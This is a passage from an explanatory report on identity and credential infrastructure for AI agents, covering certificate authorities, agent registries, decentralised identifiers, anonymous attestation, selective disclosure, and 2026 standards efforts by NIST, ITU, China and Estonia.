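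The internet's domain name system has had a single root for signed records since 2010, yet most domain owners still don't sign theirs. A common root doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to join. Device makers never agreed on a common root, and even Matter relies on a list of approved roots.

Alternatively, the manufacturer and the supplier can each run a CA and install the other's root. If each CA may vouch only for its own company's agents, as in the Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment, a stolen CA key affects only one company. The companies can also exchange roots alongside a contract, so the supplier knows whom to sue.

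This arrangement becomes harder to manage as more companies join. If n companies all deal with one another, they need n(n − 1)/2 certificate exchanges, which is 499,500 for 1,000 companies. A bridge CA reduces the number to 1,000, because each company exchanges certificates only with the bridge. US federal agencies have linked their CAs through a bridge since the early 2000s. The members rely on the bridge to check how carefully the others issue certificates, and their software has to find a path of certificates between any two members.

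Passports are a precedent that works between governments. Each country signs the chips in its own passports, and the International Civil Aviation Organization runs a directory where border agencies can get other countries' keys. ITU lists this scheme among those its group could review.

### Public registries and decentralised identifiers

A public registry lets the supplier look up an agent without earlier dealings. Agent Name Service, which ties agents to internet domains and records each version in a public log, joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026. According to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026), eleven organisations support it. It reuses domain names and web certificates, so most of the infrastructure already exists. But a domain shows only who controls an address, and a fraudster can register one that looks like the manufacturer's. Competitors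 could also use the log to see when the manufacturer changes its agents.

The service builds on web certificates, which have a mixed record. Almost any web CA can sign for almost any domain, so one careless CA can put almost any site at risk. In 2011 an intruder made DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. The main browsers now expect CAs to record certificates in public logs. Logging helps a domain's owner discover a false certificate but doesn't stop a CA from signing one.

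Decentralised identifiers don't need a registrar. The agent's owner generates a key pair, derives an identifier from the public key, and publishes a short document containing the key, often on a blockchain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* argues that central issuance is a poor fit for agents, because operators copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other or share a registrar.

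That argument is persuasive for naming agents, but not for deciding whether to trust them. A self-made identifier proves only that the same key is in use as last time, and the paper assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. The supplier would still want a signed statement that the key belongs to the manufacturer, and somebody has to issue it. The paper objects to relying on outside issuers, because an attacker who compromised one could have it approve a swapped model. It proposes comparing an agent's behaviour with its declared model instead. The many placeholder identities on Ethereum's agent registry show that an identifier alone is little reason to trust an agent.

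For a supplier that already has a contract with the manufacturer, exchanging company roots is the best of these options. A domain-based registry is more useful for first contact, as long as the supplier checks the company behind the domain before accepting a large order.

### Who removes a bad issuer?

The web's record suggests that enforcement matters at least as much as structure. A few browser makers decide which CAs to trust. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new web certificates from Entrust, a large CA, after repeated compliance failures.

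Entrust is now among the companies that want to help secure agents. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* describes a programme in which selected customers and partners will test designs for agents' identities, permissions and keys. Entrust's trouble with web certificates doesn't disqualify it, and a private CA needs no browser's approval. But agents have no equivalent of the browser makers, who find such failures and act on them.

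A small bolt supplier won't audit certificate authorities itself. It will probably accept whatever root certificates come with its ordering software, so the makers of that software, or large cloud and payment companies, could end up deciding which agents can trade.

### Credentials that services can link

The manufacturer wants suppliers to recognise its agent, but a person whose agent buys medicine, books and plane tickets may not want the three sellers to know that they share a customer. If the agent shows each seller the same certificate, anyone who obtains the sellers' records can link them by the certificate's public key or serial number.

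Using a separate certificate for each seller makes an agent harder to track, unless the certificates also contain a hash of the agent's configuration. A system prompt that mentions the owner's allergies and home town is probably unique, so its hash can be used to track the agent as easily as a key can, even though it doesn't reveal the text. A credential that describes a personal agent more precisely therefore makes it easier to track.

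Designers of the TPM faced a similar problem, because each chip has a long-lived endorsement key. Their first answer was an intermediary, often called a privacy CA:

1. The TPM creates a new attestation key for each service.
2. It sends the new public key to the intermediary with its endorsement certificate.
3. The intermediary checks that the chip is genuine and signs a certificate for the new key that doesn't identify the chip.
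4. The service sees only the new certificate.

Two services can't match these certificates by themselves, but the intermediary can, so it learns a great deal and becomes a target. It also has to be reachable whenever a chip needs a new key.

Direct anonymous attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004, removes the need to trust an intermediary with knowledge of which chip signed. An issuer certifies a secret number f inside each genuine chip without learning f. When the chip signs, it proves in zero knowledge that it holds a certified secret. The service learns that some genuine chip signed, and even the issuer can't tell which one.

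Complete anonymity would let one chip pose as a thousand customers. A service can therefore ask for a tag, which the chip calculates from the service's name:

tag = H(service name)^f mod p

Here "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by a prime number p. Suppose p is 23 and the names of the pharmacy and the bookshop hash to 2 and 3. A chip with f = 6 gives the pharmacy the tag 18 every time (2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18) and the bookshop the tag 16. A second chip with f = 9 gives the pharmacy 6. The pharmacy can recognise a returning chip, but with realistically large numbers the two shops can't tell that their tags come from the same chip. If somebody extracts a chip's f and it becomes public, every service can calculate the matching tag and refuse it.

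Anonymous attestation hides a signer only if many others could have produced the same attestation. It can hide one phone among a million of the same model, but an agent whose credential lists an unusual prompt and set of tools may be the only one of its kind. The method would therefore suit broad claims about personal agents, such as "this agent runs an approved harness", better than exact configurations.

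### Showing only part of a credential

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact from a credential and withhold the others. Suppose a government office certifies the owner's name, birth date, nationality and the fact that they are over 18. In a common method, the office adds a random value, called a salt, to each fact and hashes the two together:

entry = H(salt ‖ fact)

The office signs the list of hashed entries. At the pharmacy, the agent sends the signed list and reveals only the salt and text of the "over 18" entry. The pharmacy hashes them and looks for the result in the list. Without the salts, a curious pharmacy could hash every plausible birth date until one matched.

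Every shop sees the same signed list, so shops can still use it to link visits. The office can issue a batch of credentials with new salts, one for each visit, but shops could link those visits with the office's help. BBS+, the signature scheme Zhou proposed for confidential tool lists, avoids this by producing a fresh proof each time.

Companies are starting to offer such checks for agents. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof. A service can use it to ask who authorised an agent or to request a single fact, such as age, membership or authority to sign. Proof also runs the first service that can answer x401 requests, so its claims need outside testing. No protocol can stop a shop from demanding every field and turning away customers who refuse.

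The lack of such credentials has already disrupted access to AI models. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. A signed statement that gave a person's nationality but not their name would have allowed a narrower response. Such statements would also make it easier for governments to exclude people by nationality.

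### Plans and rules in late 2026

China has gone furthest in publishing a complete scheme. On 26 June 2026 its standards agency announced GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part series on connecting agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that registration providers verify each agent, allocate it a unique identity code and issue its credentials. They can later suspend or revoke its identity, and agents must authenticate each other before they interact. This is the registry model with centrally allocated names. But SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes the documents as "guiding technical documents", which companies aren't legally required to follow.

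In the United States, NIST, the federal standards institute, is still gathering views. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a demonstration project based on existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth. They ask basic questions, including whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with its task. The proposal initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it does not yet cover the bolt supplier's hardest case, an order from a stranger's agent.

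In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* took the firmer position that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. The post considers consumers' agents a harder case than companies' own, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may mistake it for a person. It also says the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is only in the early stages of work on credentials for agents.

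NIST followed with ten design principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they cover companies' and consumers' agents, and that NIST acknowledges today's standards don't fully meet all of them. The principles are guidance, and NIST has yet to publish its practical guide.

ITU's group is at an earlier stage. It was due to hold its first in-person meeting in Paris on 30 November and 1 December, and its second in Geneva in January. It can't issue standards itself, but sends its reports to the ITU committee responsible for X.509 or to other standards bodies. It may study whether and how X.509 could evolve to meet agents' needs.

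In June, Estonia's prime minister backed official "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A company could then let an agent view data but not make payments, or make payments only up to a limit. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* covers how a public office would check an agent's authority. That project has €1 million in funding, runs until April 2028 and has not yet tested its chosen service.

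US intelligence agencies have made a similar proposal for their own networks. Their chief information officer, Doug Cossa, said in August that the government may need digital birth certificates for agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Cossa also said agencies don't yet have a unified identity system, and that he planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

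As of early December, none of these five efforts had made credentials mandatory for agents. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so a supplier harmed by an agent has to rely on contracts and older law.

### How many agents have an identity?

The available numbers mostly measure interest. NIST received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More than 400 participants, including 48 companies, joined the launch of ITU's group, and more than 70 companies helped write China's series. These figures don't measure how many agents carry a credential.

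Figures on actual use come largely from industry. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in companies, which found 144 for every human one. That total covers all kinds of software accounts, so it is not a good measure of agents in particular. Another industry figure is that only about a fifth of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Companies that sell identity products publish many such surveys and benefit from alarming results, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. NIST's August post supports the general picture, describing it as common for people to hand their own credentials to agents.
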